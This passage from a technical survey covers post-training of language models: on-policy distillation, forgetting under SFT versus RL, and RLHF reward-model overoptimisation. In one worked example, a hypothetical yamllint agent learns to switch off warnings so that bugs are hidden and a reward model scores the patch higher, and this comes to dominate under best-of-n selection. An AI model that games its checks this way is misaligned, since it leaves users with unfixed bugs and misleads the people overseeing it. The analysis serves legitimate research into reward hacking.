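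Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, tested an extreme case by training a student mainly on problems it usually got wrong. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations, even as the KL divergence from the teacher kept decreasing. The same code raised a weaker student's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a teacher reading a wrong solution may help the student continue the error.

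The evidence for that mechanism is weak. The main test had 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. Accuracy also fell in those of the eight configurations that used RL without a teacher or direct imitation of reference solutions, which suggests that the selection of problems may have caused some of the drop, whatever the source of the training signal.

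### Less varied answers

Reverse KL can reduce the variety of a student's answers because it rewards the student for committing to one of the teacher's options. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues added forward KL at tokens where the teacher was uncertain. The chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct rose by 1.37 to 5.05 percentage points, and the largest student gained the most.

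Variety matters if the aim is to solve new problems. In Cui and colleagues' successful run with JustRL, the student's single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. But its advantage over the untrained student shrank as both got more attempts. After extra sampling and manual checks, the untrained student had solved 73 competition problems at least once, and the distilled student had solved 65 of those problems and no others.

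This comparison favours the untrained student, which got up to 1,024 attempts at the disputed problems while the distilled one got 256. It is also a poor measure of practical value, because some problems went from rarely solved to usually solved, and most users won't ask for hundreds of answers.

### Off-policy starts and better-matched prompts

If the student gives too little probability to what the teacher would do, SFT on the teacher's answers can supply the examples that on-policy distillation lacks. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B before distilling. This student stayed well ahead of one distilled without the fine-tuning, and its training was more stable. The fine-tuning was also extra training, so the gain isn't all due to better distillation.

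In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the collapse never happened when training started from the same SFT model. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 16.4%, compared with 10.2% when training started from the base model. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the loss also raised accuracy, from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though this left only about a tenth of the answers to train on.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues got no such benefit when they tried an SFT start with two larger teachers. Final accuracies were 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% for distillation alone. This may be because the student that SFT helped was a base model that hadn't yet learned to answer the way the teacher does, while both of the students it didn't help had already been through post-training. If so, an off-policy start would help mainly when missing coverage is the problem.

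Zhang and colleagues address coverage during distillation by switching to forward KL in states where the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the standard method.

Prompts closer to those the teacher was trained on also help. When Li and colleagues kept the same problems but replaced the instructions around them with the wording from JustRL's training, the student did better on all three of their tests. Using problems from a teacher's training data also improved results, but it made the student's choices much less varied, so the researchers suggest mixing in problems that the teacher hasn't trained on.

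## What off-policy training does to existing abilities

SFT on a teacher's answers can show a student options it would never have sampled, but it can also make the student worse at unrelated tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT lowered general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. RL on the same prompts often does far less damage. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer MMLU questions. SFT on a larger Llama's answers raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5. RL raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points, and the other scores didn't fall.

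Researchers disagree about why off-policy training damages existing abilities. The damage might depend on how far training moves the model, how stale its training text is, or the unfamiliar style of another model's writing. Recent experiments also suggest that much of the damage comes from training too aggressively.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used SFT and RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved the new skill with almost no change in scores on old tasks. SFT reached similar levels on the new task only with large losses on old ones, and these losses were largest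 when the new task was mathematics.

They then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss whichever method had caused it, and settled on

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and the prompts $x$ come from the new task $\tau$. A developer can measure this during training without any data from old tasks.

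Most of the evidence comes from a small image network that takes little compute to train to convergence. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained it on both handwritten digits and clothing, then on digits alone, and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For digits, any answer with the same parity as the one pictured counted as correct, so the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 for a 4, and many different policies could score 100%. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. Changes in the network's weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

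To see why RL might stay close to the original model, suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives probability 0.60 to "4", 0.05 to each of the other four even digits, and 0.20 to the odd digits together. A pass-or-fail reward trains it only to stop giving odd answers. If it stops and keeps the even answers in their old proportions, "4" rises to 0.75 and each of the others to 0.0625. The KL divergence of the new policy from the original is $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22. SFT with "0" as the label for every even digit would also give a perfect score, but the divergence would be $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3.0.

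Shenfeld and colleagues proved that sampling from the original policy and keeping only the correct answers gives the always-correct policy closest to the original in KL divergence. Under idealised conditions, RL converges to the closest such policy that the model can represent. The proofs use KL(new ‖ original), whereas the empirical law for forgetting uses KL(original ‖ new), but in the digit task the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well.

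If distance is what matters, SFT should do as well as RL when its labels are close to what the model already does. In the digit task, the team could calculate which always-correct labelling had the smallest divergence. SFT on these oracle labels forgot less than RL, and SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. So off-policy data can be harmless if learning from it requires a small enough change, and the RL algorithm itself isn't what protects old abilities.

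RL's benefit seems to come from sampling the current model rather than from lowering the probability of wrong answers, which RL also does and SFT can't. On the chemistry task, a version of RL that trained only on the model's correct samples behaved like ordinary RL, while an offline method that learned from both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT.

### Exceptions to the KL law

Chen and colleagues tested the same measure on two small language models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. Some of their results for Llama-3.2-1B show why. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number.

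| New task | Training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT on the model's own earlier answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | SFT on a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| MMLU | RL | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Countdown | SFT on the model's own earlier answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Countdown | RL | 70.6 | −0.6 |

RL on Countdown moved the model further than either kind of SFT did on MMLU, yet the model forgot nothing. Total divergence may not be comparable across tasks, since longer answers can accumulate more of it. But even on MMLU alone, the SFT model that moved further forgot less.

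Other tests also gave mixed results. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting on another. Each correlation rests on only six models. Nie also found that models that had drifted about equally far forgot different amounts.

One reason for the exceptions is that the law relies on behaviour measured only in the new task's states. For the yamllint agent, this would show how differently the model now handles bug reports, but not how differently it answers history questions. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an *old* task limits how much reward the model can lose on that task, provided that the divergence is averaged over the states the old policy visits there. A small divergence on the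 new task gives the same protection only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. The new-task measure is useful mainly because developers can rarely test every old task, and it works when changes in behaviour on the new task correlate with changes on the old ones.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT and RL on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that RL left more of the original model's internal circuits intact. The model trained with RL also learned the new task more slowly, so some of RL's advantage may come from having changed the model less overall.

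### Old and new behaviour as two peaks

Chen and colleagues ask why RL doesn't erase more old behaviour than SFT does. SFT minimises forward KL, while RL with a KL penalty amounts to minimising reverse KL, which should make the model settle on one peak of the target distribution and lose its old behaviour.

They simulated this with bell curves. In the target distribution, a large peak at −3 with 75% of the probability represented old abilities, and a smaller peak at 3.5 represented the new task. They trained a policy until its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old peak it had lost.

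When the policy had only one peak, which started near the old abilities, reverse KL lost more than forward KL, 0.70 compared with 0.64. In a second setup, the policy had two peaks. One was already in place near −3.5, and the other had to move from 0.5 to 3.5. Forward KL first stretched the second peak and then drew probability away from the old one, which lost 0.12 of its overlap. Reverse KL moved the second peak across and left the old one largely intact. But RL also began to forget when the second peak started further from its target.

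A short calculation explains what happens to the old peak under SFT. Suppose the peaks barely overlap, a share $\lambda$ of the training examples comes from the old one, and the model gives the old one a total probability of $\beta$. The part of the SFT loss that depends on $\beta$ is

$$-\lambda\log\beta-(1-\lambda)\log(1-\beta)$$

which is smallest at $\beta=\lambda$. If none of the examples show old behaviour, the best-fitting model gives it no probability at all. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this, and also that RL barely disturbs a distant old peak when its target includes that peak.

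But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The SFT side of the proof fits only new behaviour, while the RL side's target also includes old behaviour. Chen and colleagues' simulation has the same imbalance, because its forward-KL samples all come from the new peak. Part of the apparent effect of KL direction therefore comes from leaving old behaviour out of the data.

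The analogy with a language model is also loose. In the simulation, old and new behaviour share one probability distribution, so raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, so a better answer to a legal question can become more likely without making the answer to a mathematics question less likely. Learning one answer affects the other only because both depend on the same parameters, which the bell curves don't represent.

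The ablations in *Retaining by Doing* are stronger evidence than the simulation. RL for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and that penalty alone could explain why RL causes less forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for the Llama models on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

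Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't adjust each answer's reward for how well the model's other answers did. The model learned less with REINFORCE, but on most tasks it forgot as little as with the standard algorithm. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found that SFT cut a model's score on a harder version of MMLU from 47.5% to 30.6%, while RL preserved it. Chen and colleagues read that paper as crediting the reward adjustment with preventing forgetting, and their REINFORCE result counts against that explanation.

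### Fresh and stale samples

If the benefit comes from sampling from the current model, a developer needs to know how recent the samples must be. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training prompts before training began, kept the correct answers, and used them for SFT. This caused severe forgetting even though the model had written the answers itself, as in the first row of the table for Llama-3.2-1B.

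Two Qwen models were trained on new answers generated at the start of every pass through the prompts. They matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on a larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes less computation than RL, which samples at every update. SFT on answers collected during an RL run also caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

Shenfeld and colleagues' proof makes the failure of the earlier samples surprising. A model's own correct answers are samples from the closest policy that is always right, so SFT on them has nearly the same target as SFT on the oracle labels. But Chen and colleagues drew only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones twice. With so few examples, a model can learn those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from.

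Thinking Machines saw a similar effect when SFT on Qwen3-32B's own outputs lowered its instruction-following score. They attribute the drop to the fixed dataset becoming more off-policy with each update. If so, the size and number of the updates matter as well as the source of the text.

### Another model's reasoning style

Experiments from 2026 suggest that off-policy text affects a model's abilities very differently depending on whether it comes from another model or from the same model under another prompt. Researchers trained several student models on other models' answers to everyday chat requests and tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, and on IFEval. Some became much worse at mathematics problems that require long reasoning, even though the training was unrelated to those problems.

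Qwen students lost ability even after training on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The loss can also depend on the prompt. In one run, the researchers labelled two kinds of training data with different tags in the prompt, and mathematics performance fell only under the tag associated with degraded behaviour.

They tentatively concluded that the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning but doesn't use it well. For example, after training on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics with their usual headings and formulas. A small amount of SFT on the student's own earlier answers to unrelated chat requests restored most of the lost performance. So did starting the student's solution with some text written by the student as it was before the training. Models with a separate reasoning mode kept more of their ability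 if they were trained with that mode off and tested with it on, which left their reasoning style unchanged.

To test the effect of training a model on its own text from a different prompt, the researchers told each model to talk like a pirate, collected its answers, and trained it on them without the instruction. This text is off-policy and looks nothing like the model's normal output, yet training on it did little or no harm except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate speech. The model presumably still breaks a problem into steps in its usual way when it talks like a pirate.

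The quick recovery is good evidence that most of the ability was still there. It's weaker evidence that style was the cause, because training on the original model's text could also undo other changes. Some ability may also have been lost. Giving a damaged student up to 64 attempts per problem narrowed the gap to the original model but didn't close it. When the researchers trained all of a 70-billion-parameter Llama's weights, training on its own text restored only part of its performance.

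Evidence is mixed on whether surprising text does the most damage. It might, because training on a token the model considers very unlikely produces a large update. In the chat experiments, the average surprise of a teacher's answers was only weakly related to the harm they did, and lists of three-digit numbers did less harm than ordinary answers despite being more surprising. But *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* reports that limiting the updates from improbable tokens reduced forgetting on other tasks by 11.54%. These results are compatible if a few very surprising tokens matter more than the average surprise.

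*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) found a similar divide between kinds of test. At the highest learning rate tested, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. This fits a loss of the ability to write good answers better than a loss of knowledge. But scores fell with both on-policy training and SFT, so text from another model can't be the only cause.

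### Gentler SFT

Joshi and colleagues' main result is that SFT doesn't have to cause much forgetting. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the batch size, the number of examples each update averages over. With smaller batches, a model makes more updates in the same two passes through the data, so it can still learn the task in small steps.

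Each cell gives the change in the new task's score, followed by the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

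On MMLU with the 8B model, a 33-point loss disappeared and the model learned more. RL kept an advantage on the 1B model, where it caused almost no forgetting. The "original" learning rates come from Chen and colleagues' published training script. The script's rate for the 8B model is ten times the one stated in their paper, but it reproduced the severe forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate and found that the model forgot less but couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more passes over the data. They don't report lowering the batch size too. Shenfeld and colleagues varied their settings widely and still found SFT worse than RL, so tuning may not close the gap on every task.

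The result agrees with an earlier paper by Lin, Wang and colleagues, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*. With a smaller learning rate, their models learned medical calculation and a shopping-search task about as well as with a larger one and lost much less general ability, though some loss remained in some cases.

On-policy training still needs a carefully chosen learning rate. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation on text the student wrote. Like SFT, it caused severe forgetting at high learning rates, but it was safe over a wider range of rates. On science questions and tool use, well-tuned SFT did about as well as self-distillation.

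Self-distillation was clearly better on questions from the American bar exam, which neither method could learn well without larger updates. When losses on old tasks were limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. When Joshi and colleagues instead selected models by giving equal weight to new and old abilities, the SFT model lost about 19 points in mathematics and the self-distilled model lost about 2, though both lost about 23 in instruction following. So the choice of states still mattered, but mainly when the new task required a large change.

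A developer who looks only at the new task can easily choose bad settings. One SFT model scored 67.4% on tool use and another 66.3%, but the first had lost 9 more points on old abilities. This difference did not show up in the training loss or in how far the parameters had moved. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine kinds of ability.

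### Changing the mixture of data

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting much more broadly. They trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and compared each with its original version on 28 benchmarks, covering style, languages, tool use and long conversations as well as knowledge. Under matched training conditions, SFT lowered scores by an average of 12.7% relative to the original model, while training on preference pairs lowered them by 2.7%.

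The choice of tests can hide such losses. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data improved by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% of its score on multilingual tasks. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models' answers became 35.8% less wordy and the Gemma models' 39.3%, and both families got worse at reasoning. The Qwen models' style and reasoning changed much less. This pattern fits the reasoning-style explanation, although it doesn't show which change caused the other. *CapTrack* also counts some changes of style as forgetting, so a high figure doesn't always mean that a model can do less.

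Thede and colleagues then replaced the legal data with an equally large sample from Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and answers. If narrow data had caused the forgetting, the models should have forgotten less. Some abilities survived better, but others got worse. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture had similarly mixed effects.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that specialised subject matter causes the forgetting. They provide little evidence about on-policy data, because the models being trained didn't write the text in either mixture. Thede and colleagues used the same training settings for every model, so gentler SFT might have caused less forgetting on either mixture. When they limited the changes by averaging the trained model's weights with the original's, or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the models forgot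 less but also improved less in law.

Other changes to the data have worked better. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined *replay*, which mixes in text resembling a model's earlier training data, with a weak penalty on KL divergence. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters learned the new task as well as with standard LoRA training and forgot, on average, less than a seventh as much. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-peak calculation, since replay puts old behaviour back into the training distribution. *Towards On-Policy SFT* instead proposes rewriting outside answers to look more like the model's own.

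Forgetting may also be milder in released models than in laboratory comparisons. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 widely used models with the versions they were trained from. They counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly afterwards, so that new knowledge couldn't hide lost knowledge, and they corrected for lucky guesses. Instruction tuning and reasoning training from base models mostly caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture. The results for SFT and RL were so similar that the team analysed them together. The models' developers probably chose their settings and mixed their data to avoid such losses, so the comparison shows that SFT can preserve most of what a model knows, but not which precautions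 are necessary.

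## Reward models and preference data as the policy changes

RL on a model's own outputs usually does little damage to its existing abilities, but it needs a reward for every output. When a task has no test suite, developers often get the reward from a model trained on human judgements. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it runs in a loop:

1. The current policy writes two or more answers to each prompt.
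2. A person, or a model standing in for one, picks the better answer.
3. The developer fits a reward model to these choices.
4. An RL algorithm raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly.

Step 3 normally assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

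A difference of 1, for example, means that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time.

Step 4 changes the policy's responses, but the reward model was trained only on responses written before that change. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that reward models become less accurate on unfamiliar prompts and responses, and that unfamiliar responses reduce accuracy more. This matters for RLHF because it changes the responses even when the prompts stay the same.

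### How optimisation selects for errors

Suppose a reward model scores the yamllint agent's patches. At first, 69% of the patches leave the bug in place and score 0, and 30% fix it and score 1. The last 1% switch off yamllint's warnings altogether. This hides the reported problem, so the reward model scores them 2, although they are worse than no patch at all. The reward model ranks a random pair of patches wrongly only if exactly one of them switches off the warnings, which happens 2% of the time, so it would do very well on a held-out test.

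If the agent writes $n$ patches for each bug and submits the one with the highest score, it is using *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest way to optimise against a reward model.

| Patches per bug | Average score | Fixes the bug | Switches off the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 30% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 73% | 4% |
| 16 | 1.15 | 85% | 15% |
| 64 | 1.47 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 1.92 | 8% | 92% |

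The reward model's score keeps rising, but the share of fixed bugs peaks at 88% with ten patches and then collapses. Selecting the highest-scoring output also favours the outputs that the reward model overrates most, even if they were initially rare. RL has the same effect through training, which makes those rare outputs the policy's normal behaviour. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

Ordinary noise in the scores wouldn't cause the collapse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true reward of an answer with score $s$ is

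$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;s$$

With equal variances, half of any gain in score is a gain in true reward. Stronger selection therefore raises the true reward by less than the score, but never lowers it. The true reward can fall only if some errors are of a different kind, such as a large overestimate of a rare type of output.

### How far a policy can move

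It would cost too much to have people judge a policy at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, the curves were close to

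$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their true reward peaked at about the same KL divergence.

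In these experiments, the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original policy worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

How far is safe depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward:

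$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma_r$ the spread of true rewards, and $p$ the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The theory treats learning from comparisons as picking the best of several random draws, and the logarithm appears because the best of $M$ draws from a bell curve grows only as $\sqrt{2\log M}$. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy can't raise the limit. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million adds only about 4.6 to the useful KL budget.

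In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula's general shape accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward. But the proof assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about which answers are good. Sampling new pairs from a policy trained on earlier labels breaks that assumption, so the limit may not apply to repeated rounds of labelling.

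### Fresh labels

In the patch example, a second round of labelling would fix the problem quickly. Once most of the submitted patches switch off the warnings, people see and reject many such patches, and the next reward model learns to give them low scores.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tested whether this matters in practice. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on human choices among four outputs. In *offline* runs, people judged only the original model's text. In *online* runs, people kept judging text from the current policy as it trained, and the team refitted the reward model 19 times.

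Fresh labels made almost no difference on two style tasks, continuing a story happily and continuing one with vivid description. Judges split 50–50 on happy continuations and preferred the online policy 52–48 on vivid ones. On summaries, they preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed very little data, since going from 5,000 labels to 20,000 didn't help either. The original model's ability may also matter. For each type of text, only 6 of the 30 summaries it wrote were accurate, so comparisons between them contained few good summaries to learn from.

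The summarization result is also noisy. On Reddit posts, judges preferred an online policy trained with 30,000 labels to one trained with 60,000, by 60% to 40%. That difference is nearly as big as the one between online and offline training, even though more labels should have improved the policy.

Fresh labels can't correct the labellers' own mistakes. The online policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and judges preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The team suspects that some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. More rounds would have brought the reward model closer to the labellers' judgements, including the mistaken ones.

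Labelling and training at the same time was also hard to debug, and the team often noticed poor labels only after a run had finished. They recommended working in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains, and larger projects later did roughly this.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week. They used the best current policies to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture. They did this because reward models became unreliable at high scores, where the early data contained few examples.

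"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" tests whether the gains from weekly retraining on new feedback came only from having more data. It compares a policy trained using 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers with one trained using about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: early models, the best of several samples, and policies from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence for newer data, but only a third of the mixture came from the loop, and the newer answers were also better. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of matching the current policy from the benefit of higher-quality answers.

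Their final reward model agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, 70% of those between best-of-several samples, and 67% of those from the weekly loop. It had trained on all three kinds of data, so the decline can't be explained by an outdated reward model. Good answers are harder to tell apart. Similarly, in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, the helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 80.7% of pairs when they had found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible.

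Meta also collected labels weekly, more than 1.4 million in total, and trained five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new version, it gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly without them. It kept older public comparisons of other models' answers in the data and saw no harm from them.

Dropping the policy's older training data did cause problems. Up to the third version, Meta fine-tuned each model only on the best-scoring answers from the version before it. The third version was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data and reports that this fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

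### What to keep between rounds

These projects changed many things at once, so they don't show which parts of the loop matter. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the main choices in the loop over four rounds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts.

| Choice | Options | Most reliable option |
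|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds; everything | Everything |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model; an ensemble of all; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Start of each round's policy | Previous policy; partway back to its starting point; the original SFT model | The original SFT model |

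In the first round, the true reward became negative once the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive true reward even at that divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

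The advantage of keeping comparisons from every round came largely from the amount of data. By round four, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as many comparisons as the others. When the total was held constant, a reward model trained on a sample from all rounds was only slightly better than one trained on the latest round alone. The experiment therefore supports keeping old labels, but it is weak evidence that they are worth as much as new ones.

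The choice of starting policy for each round had a large effect. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Wolf and colleagues blame the policy's loss of *entropy*, meaning its answers had become less varied. In the patch example, an agent that switches off the warnings 92% of the time rarely writes a real fix for RL to reinforce, even after a new reward model gives real fixes the best scores.

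Restarting from the SFT model avoids this but discards the useful part of the earlier training. Resetting only partway to the SFT model produced steady average improvement but didn't recover the worst runs. The policy had only 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. With the larger reward model, ensembles performed nearly as well as keeping all the data, so the ranking of methods may not hold for much bigger models.

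### Reweighting old comparisons

If new labels cost too much, a developer can try to adapt the old ones. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimisation as covariate shift with a misspecified model, the case in which Shimodaira's importance weights help. A reward model that can't match human judgement everywhere makes its smallest errors on the original policy's answers, even with unlimited comparisons. After some RL, they therefore refit the reward model to the same comparisons with each pair weighted by

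$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_i(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the policy that wrote the answers, $\pi_i$ is the current policy, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. They then continue RL with the new reward model, and also measure the KL penalty from $\pi_i$ instead of $\pi_1$.

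When a 1-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, the share of its summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary RL to 71.4% with one refit and 73.6% with two. The method also outperformed ordinary RL with larger models and on a chatbot task.

A second experiment, with one run per row, suggests that the weights themselves deserve only part of the credit:

| Training | Win rate against reference summaries |
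|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6% |
| Same, with the optimiser and value function reset | 60.0% |
| Same, with the KL penalty measured from the newer policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Most of the gain from one refit comes from moving the reference for the KL penalty. Ratios between products of many token probabilities can be enormous, so Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and leaves the weights almost uniform. Every unweighted run in the table kept the original reward model, so some of the remaining gain could come simply from fitting a new one, which may make different mistakes.

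Like any importance weights, these can't make up for missing examples. If none of the labelled patches switch off the warnings, the developer needs new labels.

### Direct preference optimisation and coverage

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy in step 4 is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers are compared. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimises

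$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues found for overoptimisation in RL also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

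*Offline* DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, while in *online*, or on-policy, DPO the current model writes new pairs after each update, usually with another model judging them. Online versions have often done better, and coverage is one possible explanation.

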